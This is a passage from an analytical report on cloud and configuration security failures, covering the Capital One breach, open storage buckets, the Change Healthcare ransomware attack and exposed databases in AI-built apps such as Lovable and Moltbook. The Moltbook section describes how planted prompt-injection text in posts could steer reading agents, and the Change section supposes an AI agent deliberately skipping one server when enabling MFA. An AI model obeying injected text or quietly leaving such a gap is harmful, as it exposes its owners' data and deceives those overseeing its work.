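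Much of this fits Capital One, where the broad role, the unfinished security tools and the audit findings without consequences were all latent failures. In a later MIT study, *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach*, Khan, Kabanov and colleagues (2023) traced the failures from technical settings up to senior managers, the board and government regulators. They warn that an organisation which fixes only the visible mistake leaves the conditions for the next breach in place. This is a convincing argument about what the bank should repair, because correcting the firewall without changing the role behind it would have left the customers' records one mistake away from theft.

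The objection has less force against the narrower claim that a single change can be decisive. A change is decisive if it is enough to cause serious harm given everything else as it stands, including the existing roles, alarms, stored data and latent failures. If the firewall's role can't read anything important, a bad firewall edit removes one layer of protection. At Capital One, the bank's older weaknesses made such an edit decisive, and it exposed the records of 100 million people.

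The order of the two changes also matters, because whichever came second exposed the data. The public records do not show whether someone misconfigured the firewall before or after the role became too broad. In either case, a reviewer who looked only at the second edit would have seen something fairly ordinary, either a firewall adjustment or extra read permissions for an existing role.

Reason's theory also needs adjusting for deliberate attacks. In an accident, several weaknesses have to line up by chance, which may take years. Thompson instead searched for places where they had already lined up, and she could check millions of addresses.

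### The other companies with the same mistake

Capital One was one of many victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson exploited web application firewalls that certain AWS customers had misconfigured. She used the same method each time. She scanned for servers where the misconfiguration let outside commands through, took the credentials of a role, listed the storage buckets and copied what she could.

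The mistake was apparently common. Owl Cyber Defense's *Capital One as a Canary in the Cloud Coal Mine* reports that penetration testers often find this combination of a misconfigured firewall and an AWS setup open to forged requests.

Thompson used the same method on many entities, with very different results. According to the Ninth Circuit, she obtained credentials from at least 200 and stole data from at least 30 of them, including the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One.

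The judges partly explain the drop from 200 to 30 by noting that Thompson downloaded data only "if the credentials permitted". Some of the other entities probably escaped because their roles could not read anything worth taking, but the records do not show how many. Others may have had little in their buckets, and Thompson may not have tried them all. She was also short of space, and wrote in a chat in June 2019 that she had to find somewhere to store what she had taken.

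There is less evidence about why Capital One's loss was so much larger than those of the other 29 or more victims. The indictment describes seven of the others, including a state agency, a foreign telecoms conglomerate, a public research university and a company that supplies learning technology to colleges. Organisations like these can hold records on a great many people, so the type of victim alone does not explain the difference. The indictment gives no record counts for any of the seven. Prosecutors would have had good reason to mention a second loss of tens of millions of records, so the other losses were probably far smaller, but this is an inference from what the indictment omits.

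Thompson does not appear to have chosen Capital One for its data. A 2019 Cloud Security Alliance analysis left open whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic. The later indictment makes opportunism more likely, because it dates intrusions at three other victims to 5, 7 and 12 March, before the theft from Capital One, and at two more to 28 March and 5 April, after it.

Thompson also used stolen credentials to create servers in some victims' accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them, and the victims were billed for the servers. A role that cannot read customer records may still be able to run up costs, so the number of stolen records does not measure all the harm a weak setting can allow.

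The count of 200 also includes only firewalls from which Thompson got credentials. Other firewalls may have had the same wrong setting on machines without a role, and those would not appear in the count. Among all companies that made the mistake, the share that lost data was therefore probably below 15%.

A security team that had studied the other 199 cases before March 2019 might reasonably have concluded, correctly, that companies with this misconfiguration usually lose no data, and still have badly misjudged the risk at Capital One. To recognize that risk, the team would have needed to know which buckets the firewall's role could read and whose records were in them, and neither fact appears in the firewall's settings.

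## Public cloud storage: a common error with very unequal harm

To copy Capital One's files, Thompson needed both a firewall that passed on her requests and a role that could read the buckets. A stranger needs only the address to copy files from a public bucket, so one wrong setting can be enough to expose them.

This mistake has exposed some very large datasets, including files on about 198 million American voters. Researchers have also searched for open buckets on a scale of millions and set up decoys to see who visits them. As a result, there is much better evidence of how common this mistake is and how quickly strangers notice it than there is for firewall errors like Capital One's.

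### Deep Root Analytics: 198 million voters

On 12 June 2017, Chris Vickery, who looked for badly secured data for the security company UpGuard, found an Amazon storage bucket belonging to Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee. According to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017), anyone with an internet connection could download 1.1 terabytes from it. The files contained voters' names, dates of birth, home addresses and phone numbers, along with estimates of their ethnicity, religion and political views.

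Vickery explained in Dark Reading's *RNC Voter Data on 198 Million Americans Exposed in the Cloud* that Deep Root had set the files to public instead of private. The same bucket held another 24 terabytes that outsiders could not open, so a reviewer who tested a few files at random could easily have concluded that the bucket was safe.

Channel Futures' *Faulty AWS S3 Configuration Exposes Personal Data of 198M U.S. Voters* reports that Deep Root's founder, Alex Lundry, dated the start of the files' exposure to an update of the company's security settings on 1 June. UpGuard wrote only that the length of the exposure was unknown. Deep Root closed the bucket on the night of 14 June, shortly after Vickery notified federal authorities, so the exposure lasted about two weeks if Lundry is right.

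The company said it did not believe anyone had hacked its servers, according to Snopes (2017). This offers limited reassurance, because the files were public and could be copied without hacking. At least one outsider, Vickery, copied all of them in about two days. He wanted to report the problem, but someone else could have copied the files earlier, and there is no public evidence of whether anyone did.

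### Toyota and Microsoft: years in the open

In May 2023, Toyota announced that data on about 2.15 million customers in Japan had been open to outsiders from November 2013 to April 2023. A subsidiary kept the data in a cloud system that was set to public instead of private. The data came from Toyota's connected-car services and included each car's chassis number and its location at particular times.

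Toyota said that outsiders could not identify customers from this data alone, but anyone who knew where a customer lived could probably have picked out the car parked there every night. Toyota disclosed the error itself, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it had lacked an active way to detect data that had become public. The company found no sign of misuse, but few companies keep access logs for nine years, so it may not have been able to check the whole period.

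Microsoft exposed data through a link rather than a public bucket. In 2020, its AI researchers shared image-recognition models by posting a GitHub link to download them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure lets an owner create links that carry their own permissions, so a visitor needs no password. The researchers meant to share only the models, but their link opened the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes, and let visitors change and delete files.

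The cloud security company Wiz found the link and reported it in June 2023. The account contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Microsoft disabled the link within two days, but by then it had worked for almost three years. It was set to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data, and no misuse is publicly known. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models, which other people were downloading.

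### Exposure without proof of theft

All three cases are exposures, meaning that strangers could have read the data. Capital One's was a proven theft. An owner often can't tell whether exposed data was stolen, because reading a file does not change it. Continella, Polino and colleagues, in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, surveyed Amazon buckets in 2018 and could read the permission lists of about 13,000 of them. The great majority of those had access logging switched off, which was the default. Without logs, an owner who notices the wrong setting months later has little evidence of whether anyone copied the data.

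The size of an exposure is also a poor guide to whether anyone exploited it. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* website served visitors a script that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Continella and colleagues recount that the site loaded files from a bucket where anyone could overwrite them, and that someone had done so. The misuse was proven, even though it involved no customer records.

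### How many buckets are open

Nobody publishes a list of bucket names, so researchers have to find the names before they can survey the buckets. Continella and colleagues generated 8.6 million candidates from short letter combinations and altered dictionary words. They took others from links on popular websites and from records of past address lookups. They found 240,461 existing buckets this way.

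They then tested what an anonymous visitor could do with each bucket. They requested a list of its files, checked whether a random sample of up to 30 would open, and tried to upload a short note explaining the problem to the owner. About 14% of the buckets listed their files, 11% had files that anyone could read, and 2.7% accepted the upload. These figures match the paper's results table, though its introduction gives slightly lower ones.

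Many of these buckets were probably public on purpose. More than half of the files in them were JPEG images, and companies often keep the pictures for their websites in a public bucket. Continella and colleagues did not open any files, so they judged them by their file extensions. They found database copies in 249 readable buckets and backups in 169. Adding every other category they listed, such as encryption keys and password stores, brings the total to at most 560 buckets, about 2% of the readable ones.

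That share is probably too low, because their guesses favoured short names. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the guessing method and found that nearly all its correct guesses were three or four characters long, while 98% of the names they found in address-lookup records and web searches were longer. Public buckets with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were also twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names.

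Cable and colleagues borrowed methods from password cracking instead. People tend to name buckets the way they choose passwords, by combining familiar words in familiar orders, so a program can learn the patterns from known names and guess new ones. The team combined these guesses with several existing collections to compile a list of 2.1 million buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba clouds. About 173,000 of them listed their files publicly. The paper reports this share as 13%, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million.

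About 18,000 of the public buckets (10.6%) contained files whose names suggested sensitive data. That is a little under 1% of all buckets in the collection. The files included a travel agency's 8,000 travel documents, some of them passports, and an identity protection company's customer invoices. File names are imperfect evidence, because a file called "backup" may hold nothing private, and a passport scan called "image4.jpg" would probably have escaped notice.

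Cable and colleagues also found 636 private Amazon buckets whose permissions anyone could change. A stranger could have made one of them public, copied the contents and made it private again, and a scan before or after would have counted it as private.

### What the 3% figure measures

Cable and colleagues write that about 3% of public buckets had already been exploited. They looked for identical files that the same visitor had left in many different buckets, and found them in 4,769. The files contained either a warning to the owner that the bucket was open or something trivial, such as the word "test". The 3% is therefore the share of public buckets where an outsider had demonstrably left a file, not the share that had data stolen, and many of those outsiders meant well.

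As an estimate of theft, the figure could be too high or too low. Most of the visitors who left warnings may have taken nothing, and a thief who only downloads would not be counted because they would leave no file behind.

The warnings did not help much. In 46% of cases, the owner kept adding files to the bucket, sometimes for years. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to close or disappear over the following month as other public buckets last updated that year. Buckets with warnings from 2019 or earlier were less likely to close than buckets without warnings, presumably because attentive owners had already acted and the remaining owners were not checking their buckets.

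A survey of this kind cannot count buckets whose names nobody guessed. It would also miss Microsoft's link, because a scanner that tried to access that storage account without the link would have been denied.

### Decoys and their visitors

Researchers have also studied the risk by deliberately leaving buckets open and recording who visits. In October 2020, Cable and colleagues created 35 decoy buckets on each of the three clouds. Visitors arrived within 24 hours. Over about four months the decoys received 563 requests, mostly on Amazon, but nobody tried to upload anything, and visitors seemed to open files by hand only twice.

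Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues ran larger experiments on Amazon's cloud for *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023). In February 2022 they opened 112 decoys and kept them up for six months. Some had names that mentioned a company, a university or a government agency, such as "teslaproduction". Others had names taken from common scanning tools or made up of 16 random characters. Each contained the same tempting files, including an invented client list with Social Security numbers.

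The first visitor listed the contents of "walmartdownload" after 40 minutes. The first upload came on day 10 and consisted of instructions for making the bucket private. The first download came on day 27, from "tesladownload", and on average 78 days passed before someone downloaded a file from a decoy.

All the decoy buckets had the same contents and permissions, but the number of visitors varied greatly with the bucket's name. Buckets named after companies drew visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each. Those with random names that the researchers had not published anywhere drew visits from about one, and nobody downloaded anything from them. Two owners could therefore make the same mistake with the same data and face very different levels of exposure.

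In October 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues investigated how visitors used the files they downloaded. They named 120 decoy storage buckets after large American companies and put a document in each, with a username and password for a server that supposedly held the key to encrypted financial files. The password changed every hour, so they could match each login attempt to a particular download.

Visitors from 182 internet addresses downloaded the document, and eight of them then tried the login. The paper's conclusion that these eight followed the instructions precisely overstates its evidence. The instructions were to add a three-digit number to the password, but only three visitors tried all 1,000 possibilities. The other five tried eight passwords at most. The researchers traced one of those five to NetSPI, a company that tests other firms' security, and it had not added the number. Still,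 all eight tried to enter a stranger's server with a password they had found, which is illegal in most countries. Only one visitor used the contact address in the document to report the open bucket, and then repeatedly asked for a reward.

About 4% of the addresses that downloaded the document therefore tried to use it. That rate is not a good estimate for real data. Someone can sell a customer list or use it for fraud without touching a server the researchers control, so their method would miss this misuse. The researchers also chose the bucket names as bait, and most real buckets are probably less attractive than one that seems to belong to Oracle or American Express.

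### Working keys in open buckets

The harm from an open bucket can extend well beyond its own files if one of them contains a password or key. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, looked for such secrets in early 2024 using a commercial search engine for open buckets, which listed about 453,000 on four clouds at the time. They downloaded file types that often contain keys and checked whether the keys still worked, without using them for anything else.

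The researchers found 215 working keys in 192 files. Even if each file had been in a different bucket, that would be only about one open bucket in 2,400. The true proportion must be higher, since they searched only ten types of file and only for keys they could test harmlessly. They also left out keys that no longer worked, some of which may have caused damage while they were active.

A few of the keys were very powerful. One gave access to the control panel of an organisation's security software, where an intruder could have changed the firewall rules and set the system to ignore an attack. Another, from a government body, gave access to 230 more buckets, some of which appeared to hold financial data and backups. A scanner that recorded only whether a bucket was public would have counted the bucket containing that key the same as one full of product photographs.

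El Yadmani and colleagues identified the owners of 160 of the keys and notified them through a Dutch volunteer organisation that handles such reports. The owners acted on 95 of them. For 25 of those, they closed the file or the bucket but left the key working, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. The researchers suggest that some owners feared breaking their own systems, because many programs may depend on the same key.

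Owners did nothing about the other 65 keys during the five months of monitoring. The researchers could not identify owners for 50 more, so they reported those to the cloud providers. Only Amazon replied, saying that fixing such problems was the customer's job.

The government body's key also shows that a repair may not last. The owner made the file private a day after the report, but six days later the researchers found through monitoring that it was public again. They suspect that an automatic process had republished it with the old permissions. If so, the owner had corrected the file without correcting the process that produced it. The owner later made the file private again, still without cancelling the key.

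### The race between finding and fixing

An open bucket leads to a loss only if a stranger copies its contents before the owner closes it. The decoys give a rough idea of how much time the owner has. Suppose the chance of a first download is the same every day and the average wait is the 78 days that Izhikevich and colleagues measured. Then a bucket left open for one day has about a 1% chance of having a file downloaded. The chance rises to about 9% after a week and nearly 80% after four months.

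Cable and colleagues waited four months for Amazon to warn them about their decoys. Izhikevich and colleagues heard sooner, but Amazon contacted them about only four of their 232 decoys, and at least some of those warnings came after a person had reported the bucket. If an owner relies on the cloud provider to notice an open bucket, someone else will therefore often find it first. Amazon has since made it harder to open a new bucket by accident, but that change does not close buckets that were already open.

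The earlier example of an agent that opens the shop's invoice bucket assumed a one in 1,000 chance that a stranger finds it before the next edit. If a stranger takes 78 days on average to find the bucket, and the shop makes 50 edits a week, the chance is about one in 560. This raises the expected cost of opening the bucket for a single edit from $2,000 to about $3,600, which is still fairly low-stakes, provided someone closes the bucket at the next edit.

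These rough figures are probably too pessimistic for most buckets, because the average seems to leave out decoys that nobody downloaded from, and the first person to download a file may be a researcher like Vickery. They may be too optimistic for a famous company. The decoys also date from 2022, and scanning has probably become cheaper since then.

Owners can act quickly once someone tells them about an exposure. Of the 160 keys that El Yadmani and colleagues reported, owners had dealt with 54 by the day after the notice. Microsoft disabled its link within two days of being told, after almost three years of apparently not knowing about the problem. Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone told the owner, so an hourly automatic check of every bucket for public access would shorten the exposure far more than faster repairs would.

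Such a check would probably have ended Toyota's exposure more than nine years sooner. It would not have caught Microsoft's link, because the storage account was private, and it can't undo a copy that someone made in the first hour. The risk of such an early copy is tiny for a bucket with an obscure name, but if a well-known company's bucket has a guessable name, a visitor may list its files within 40 minutes. If one of those files is a working key, the owner has to cancel it even if the bucket is already closed.

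## Change Healthcare, 2024: a remote login without a second check

On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to the network of Change Healthcare, a US company that passes medical claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The remote-access page required only a password. Nine days later, the criminals encrypted the company's systems, and many hospitals and pharmacies could no longer collect insurers' payments in the usual way.

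In the Capital One and open-bucket cases, the main danger was that strangers could copy data. The criminals who broke into Change Healthcare copied data on about 192.7 million people and also stopped a service that much of US health care used every day.

### The password and the nine days that followed

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires people to prove who they are in at least two ways when they log in, such as a password and a code from their phone. A thief who has only the password can't get in. Some thieves trick employees into giving them the code too, but that takes more work than buying a password.

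Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate Finance Committee that the attackers got in through a Citrix portal, which lets employees open their work desktop remotely (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The portal did not have MFA. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Witty also told Congress that the company was fairly confident someone had stolen the password and sold it on the dark web before the attack.

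The attackers moved from the portal to other machines. They gained higher permissions and reached the company's Active Directory server, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, its written answers to senators. An Active Directory server manages an organisation's accounts, so whoever controls it can usually create accounts and set their permissions. The attackers copied patient data between 17 and 20 February. On 21 February they launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner cannot use them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell.

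UnitedHealth detected the ransomware that day. It did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres from everything else, which caused some of the interruption. Witty said the shutdown was extremely disruptive but right, and that there was no evidence the attack had spread beyond Change.

By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change before the attack could process claims again. Payments took longer to recover, and at the end of April Change was processing about 86% of its payment volume before the attack.

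### What the ransom bought

UnitedHealth paid the attackers $22 million in bitcoin. Witty said that the decision was his and that his overriding priority was to protect people's health information. The attackers could promise to delete the data, but the company had no way to check that they had deleted every copy. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, claimed the attack and had worked with an affiliate, so more than one party may have held the data before the payment.

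Teiss reported that another group, RansomHub, said it had 4 terabytes of Change's data. Someone also posted 22 screenshots on the dark web for about a week, some showing patients' information. UnitedHealth Group told senators that it had seen no further publication. In January 2025 the company said it was not aware of any misuse, according to Lagasse in *190 million people affected by Change Healthcare cyberattack*. The payment may have discouraged the criminals from publishing more, but it did not restore the company's control of the data or spare it from rebuilding Change's systems.

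Change took more than a year to count the people whose data the attackers may have taken. Its first report to HHS, the US health department, in July 2024 gave the number as 500, the minimum for the department's public list of large breaches. Change had sent about 100 million notices by October. Its estimate rose to about 190 million people in January 2025 and to 192.7 million, more than half the US population, on 31 July 2025. The company could not remove every duplicate because the spelling of people's names varied, according to TechTarget, so even this figure is approximate.

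Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* put the expected cost at up to $1.6 billion of UnitedHealth's 2024 profit, about six times what Capital One paid in its fine and customer settlement. The estimate dates from May 2024, so it can't include the outcome of later lawsuits. In December 2025, a federal judge allowed negligence and consumer-protection claims against Change to proceed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack lawsuit withstands dismissal bid*.

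### Hospitals and pharmacies during the outage

Change is a clearinghouse, a company that forwards claims from hospitals and doctors to the right insurers. It also lets a hospital or pharmacy check whether a patient's insurance covers a treatment. When a clearinghouse stops working, doctors can still treat patients, but they may not know whether the insurer will pay, and they have to find another way to send the bill.

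The American Hospital Association surveyed US hospitals from 9 to 12 March 2024 and received almost 1,000 responses. Of the hospitals that responded, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% a direct impact on patient care (AHA, 2024). Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' procedures, such as approving a treatment in advance. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* also reports that a third said the attack had disrupted more than half their revenue.

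These figures probably overstate the typical effect. The association represents hospitals that wanted financial help, and the hospitals with the worst problems had the most reason to respond.

Hannah Neprash and colleagues later measured the loss using payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Among hospitals that applied for and received emergency funding, Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% over six weeks compared with the year before, according to the University of Minnesota. Revenue at these 476 hospitals rose above 2023 levels in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, so at least part of the money was delayed rather than lost.

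Payment delays can harm hospitals even when all the money eventually arrives. A hospital that receives $1 million a day less than usual for six weeks has to keep paying its nurses while it is $42 million short. Government relief exceeded the actual losses of most hospitals that received it. But the researchers also found strong evidence that many hospitals with disrupted revenue got no relief, according to Healthcare Dive. By mid-May, UnitedHealth had advanced about $7 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers in early payments and interest-free loans.

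The harm to patients is harder to measure. UnitedHealth estimated that more than 90% of the country's roughly 70,000 pharmacies had to change how they processed claims, but said that only a small number of patients could not get their prescriptions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Some patients faced much higher prices because the pharmacy could not bill their insurance. In a collection of cases from the pharmacists' association NCPA (2024), a North Carolina pharmacy described one such patient, who was homebound and had been stable on a drug for conditions such as schizophrenia. One of the senators mentioned a patient in Rhode Island who waited ten days for a prescription. These cases are believable, but they don't show how many people became ill.

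The harm from an outage also grows each day, so a fast recovery can prevent most of it, whereas a fast response to a data theft can't undo the disclosure. Late payments can make up for some of the loss from an outage, but they don't help a patient who missed a dose in March.

### One server outside the policy

UnitedHealth's policy required MFA on applications reachable from outside the company. The portal therefore had less protection than its owner intended, so it was misconfigured even if nobody ever changed its settings.

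The server dated from before UnitedHealth bought Change in October 2022. UnitedHealth said it was still bringing the server up to its standards when the attackers logged in, about 16 months after the purchase. At the hearings, Witty said the company was still trying to work out why the server had no MFA.

Senators asked in writing whether the server had violated the policy or whether the policy exempted older servers. UnitedHealth Group repeated that the policy required MFA and that the server was old, which does not settle the question. The senators also asked whether outside audits had found that the server lacked MFA. The company described its audit framework but did not answer.

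If the portal never had MFA, a reviewer who checked every edit to Change's settings would have missed the problem, because no edit had caused it. To find it, someone would have had to list every login page that outsiders could reach and test each one. An AI agent could leave a similar gap if a company asked it to turn on MFA for 1,000 servers and it skipped one, by accident or on purpose. A thief with a password for that server could still get in, even though the other 999 had MFA.

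Witty testified that UnitedHealth stops more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, though Bloomberg Government noted that it was unclear what the company counted as an attempt. Even if each was a serious attack, stopping that many does not limit the harm from one that succeeds.

By 1 May, UnitedHealth had MFA on all its external systems. This made future password thefts less dangerous, but it did not recover any data or restore any service. Microsoft, by contrast, ended its exposure by disabling its researchers' link before any known misuse.

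Turning on MFA at Change Healthcare on 11 February would probably have prevented the attack at almost no cost. Doing so a day or two later might not have worked, because attackers already inside can find other accounts to use.

### How much the missing check explains

WUSF's headline, *Hack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication, UnitedHealth CEO testifies* (2024), is a fair account of how the attackers got in, but it doesn't explain why they had nine days inside the network or why recovery took so long. As at Capital One, older weaknesses made a single gap far more harmful.

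The attackers also needed a working password, but criminals routinely steal and sell passwords, which is why companies use MFA.

The time the attackers spent inside the network is a better argument against blaming the breach on a single error. Thompson probably copied Capital One's files too quickly for a person to stop her, but the attackers at Change first logged in five days before they began copying. An alarm when they gained higher permissions might well have given a person time to respond. Stricter separation between the remote desktops and the rest of the network could also have limited what they reached.

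Recovery was slow largely because the attack locked up the backups as well as the main systems. Change had duplicate servers in separate data centres, which would have kept it running if one server or data centre had failed, but the main and backup systems were not isolated from each other. Witty called this the root cause of the slow recovery, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also said storing backups in the cloud would have been safer, according to Government Technology.

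In its later written answers, UnitedHealth said it could use backups from before the attack, but only after building new systems it could be sure were clean. It replaced thousands of laptops, changed passwords and keys, and had at least two outside firms scan each service before relaunching it. With isolated backups and clean systems to run them on, Change might have restored service much sooner. The patients' data would still have been stolen, because the attackers finished copying it the day before they encrypted anything.

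Multi-factor authentication would probably have prevented both the theft and the outage, and it was far cheaper than rebuilding the backups or the network. So it is reasonable to blame the missing check for the attack, but not for the full extent of the harm.

### Dependence on one company

The harm spread across the country because so many organisations relied on Change. The hospital association says Change handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records. A senator put its share of US medical claims at 40%, while Witty said it processed about 6% of all payments. Claims and payments are different things, so the two percentages are compatible, but each side had a reason to choose the one it used.

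A company's share of the market matters less if its customers can easily go elsewhere. In the hospital survey, 67% of respondents said switching clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research discusses the attack alongside single points of failure, which are parts of a system with no ready substitute if they fail. It notes that earlier cyberattacks had also shown companies to be more critical than people had realized.

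The Justice Department had tried and failed to block UnitedHealth's purchase of Change, according to Fierce Healthcare. UnitedHealth argues that its size made the health system less vulnerable, because it had the money and staff to rebuild Change and support providers. As UnitedHealth says, the old server and many of the customers came with Change, but the purchase made UnitedHealth responsible for both, and it had not fixed the server by February 2024.

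The same missing check at a small clearinghouse could have let attackers in just as easily, but the attack would have interrupted care and payments at far fewer hospitals. As with Capital One's firewall, a reviewer could not have seen this difference from the settings alone. They would also have needed to know which services ran behind the portal, how many hospitals used them and whether those hospitals had an alternative.

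UnitedHealth now encourages its clients to have at least two ways to send claims. A second route should make another outage less damaging, but a hospital that uses two clearinghouses has to trust both with its patients' records.

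## Lovable and Moltbook: open databases in applications written by AI

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found badly protected databases in applications that AI had written almost entirely. One scan found them in 170 websites, all built with Lovable, a service that creates an application from a plain-language description. Another team found an open database behind Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could read the login tokens of 1.5 million accounts. In both cases, the applications worked normally but lacked proper rules about who could read which parts of the database.

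### Row-level security

Lovable's customers and Moltbook both kept their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. In a traditional design, a visitor's browser requests a page from the application's server, and the server determines which data to fetch. With Supabase, the browser can query the database directly, using a key in the page's code that any visitor can find. Supabase intends this key to be public, which is safe as long as the database itself limits what someone with the key can see.

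Row-level security sets this limit by deciding which rows of a database table each user may read or change. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares it to adding a condition to every query. If a customer of an online shop requests all invoices, the database adds "where the customer is the person asking" and returns only that customer's invoices.

Before it applies this rule, the database checks whether the visitor's role may use the table. On older Supabase projects, the role for people who have not signed in gets every privilege on each new table by default, including changing and deleting rows, so row-level security is the only protection. If it is off, anyone who copies the key from the page can read and rewrite the whole table. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*, which describes an automatic check for this error, calls it "a critically unsafe configuration".

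As with an overly broad role, ordinary use doesn't reveal the error. The shop's page requests only the customer's own invoices, so it looks right even if the database would return everyone's. An AI agent or a beginner who tests only whether the page works will notice a rule that is too strict, because the page breaks, but won't notice a missing rule.

The rule can also be present but wrong, for example if its condition is true for everybody. Alex Stamos, security chief at SentinelOne, said in Albergotti's (2025) *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that users can be connected directly to a database correctly, but that "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low".

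### Lovable: 170 websites with the same gap

Matt Palmer, who reported the problem, worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. On 20 March 2025 he was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. According to his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), he altered one of the page's queries and received the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. When he pointed this out on Twitter, Lovable denied the problem and then deleted its tweets and the site, which later returned.

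The next day, Palmer and his colleague Kody Low ran a script on the homepages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. The script recorded each page's requests for outside data and tried to change them into requests for everything. It found 303 addresses with inadequate row-level security across 170 projects, or 10.3% of those scanned. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services such as Google Maps. Palmer and Low had obtained the list of projects in much the same way, because the showcase site also lacked row-level security.

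The true share may have been higher, since the script checked only homepages and never logged in. But some of the open tables may have held nothing private. Albergotti reports that all 170 sites exposed information about their users, while Palmer claims only that their settings were inadequate and gives examples of what he found.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. By his account, the company confirmed receipt three days later and did not reply again. On 14 April another engineer posted that he had got into several of the showcased sites in 47 minutes and found home addresses and the amounts people owed. Lovable released a security scan ten days later, but it checked only whether a row-level rule existed, not whether the rule was correct.

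Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May. The rule now seemed to work for requests from signed-in users, but when he removed the login details from a request, he could read everything in the database. He could also write to it, and he added a record for himself that was marked as paid, although he had not paid.

He published the finding on 29 May. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, confirms that strangers could read or write to the databases of Lovable's sites. The entry also marks the finding as disputed, because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The company responded on X that "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

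Lovable has a point, because each database belonged to a customer who could have changed the setting. But Albergotti reported that in April Lovable had told those customers that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help them even if they knew nothing about security. A customer who believed this had little reason to look for the setting. The gap was a misconfiguration in each application, but the same tool kept producing it, so it spread across applications as a bug in shared software would.

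### Moltbook: one database and 1.5 million tokens

Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and talk to each other, became popular within days in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. He made it by vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI system and letting the system write it with little human review.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found its Supabase key in the page's code within minutes. Row-level security was missing, so the key gave access to the whole database of about 4.75 million records. These included 1.5 million tokens, each of which gave full control of one agent's account, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained validly formatted OpenAI API keys, which users had shared because they thought the messages were private.

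Wiz reports 35,000 exposed email addresses, but its description suggests more, since it mentions personal information on over 17,000 account owners and another 29,631 addresses from a sign-up list. Those 17,000 owners held all 1.5 million accounts, an average of about 88 each.

Strangers could write to the database as well as read it. Wiz confirmed this by changing the text of an existing post. An attacker could have edited any post to include hidden instructions for the agents that read it, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that followed them could have done harm outside Moltbook, for example if its owner had given it access to their email.

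Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the first tables at 23:29. It closed more private tables at 00:13. The researchers then found that they could still edit posts, which Moltbook blocked at 00:44. At 00:50 they found three more open tables, including the sign-up list, and Moltbook had secured everything by 01:00. The repair took just under three hours, compared with the 69 days between Palmer's first email to Lovable and his publication.

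Wiz traced the exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting", but the setting applies to each table separately, so Moltbook had to correct it several times. A maintainer working alone might have stopped after the first fix. It is unclear who else had accessed the database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same gap independently, and an attacker could have copied the tokens without telling anyone.

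### How often models write insecure settings

These two cases don't show whether AI does worse than people. The best comparison so far is in *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026). Shaw asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, to write infrastructure files for 100 tasks. Some models ran in several modes, which made 12 configurations in all. Shaw ran three scanning programs on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 templates written by people, and counted the warnings per resource, such as a server or a bucket. Short files get more warnings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size.

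Every configuration received 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human templates. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files that declared a single resource. For files with twenty or more, it was 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw points out that five-line files are also the ones people are least likely to review carefully.

A large complication is that 52 of the 100 tasks were requests for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that complied was following instructions rather than making a mistake. Without those tasks, the configurations still ranged from about 2.4 to 4.2 times the human rate, depending partly on who classified the tasks. Only 10 to 15 tasks specified nothing about security either way. On these, the ratio was 4.0 under Shaw's classification and 2.5 under an independent one. Shaw concludes that there are too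 few of them to measure what models do by default.

A warning also does not mean that a breach is likely. Two of the three scanners rate severity, and they rated about 3% of their warnings on the models' files as critical. Only about a third of the leading models' files were valid, so most of the errors in them could not have gone live without further edits. The human templates came from public collections of reference and production-style code, which may be tidier than what a company writes in a hurry. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found overly broad administrator permissions in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it examined.

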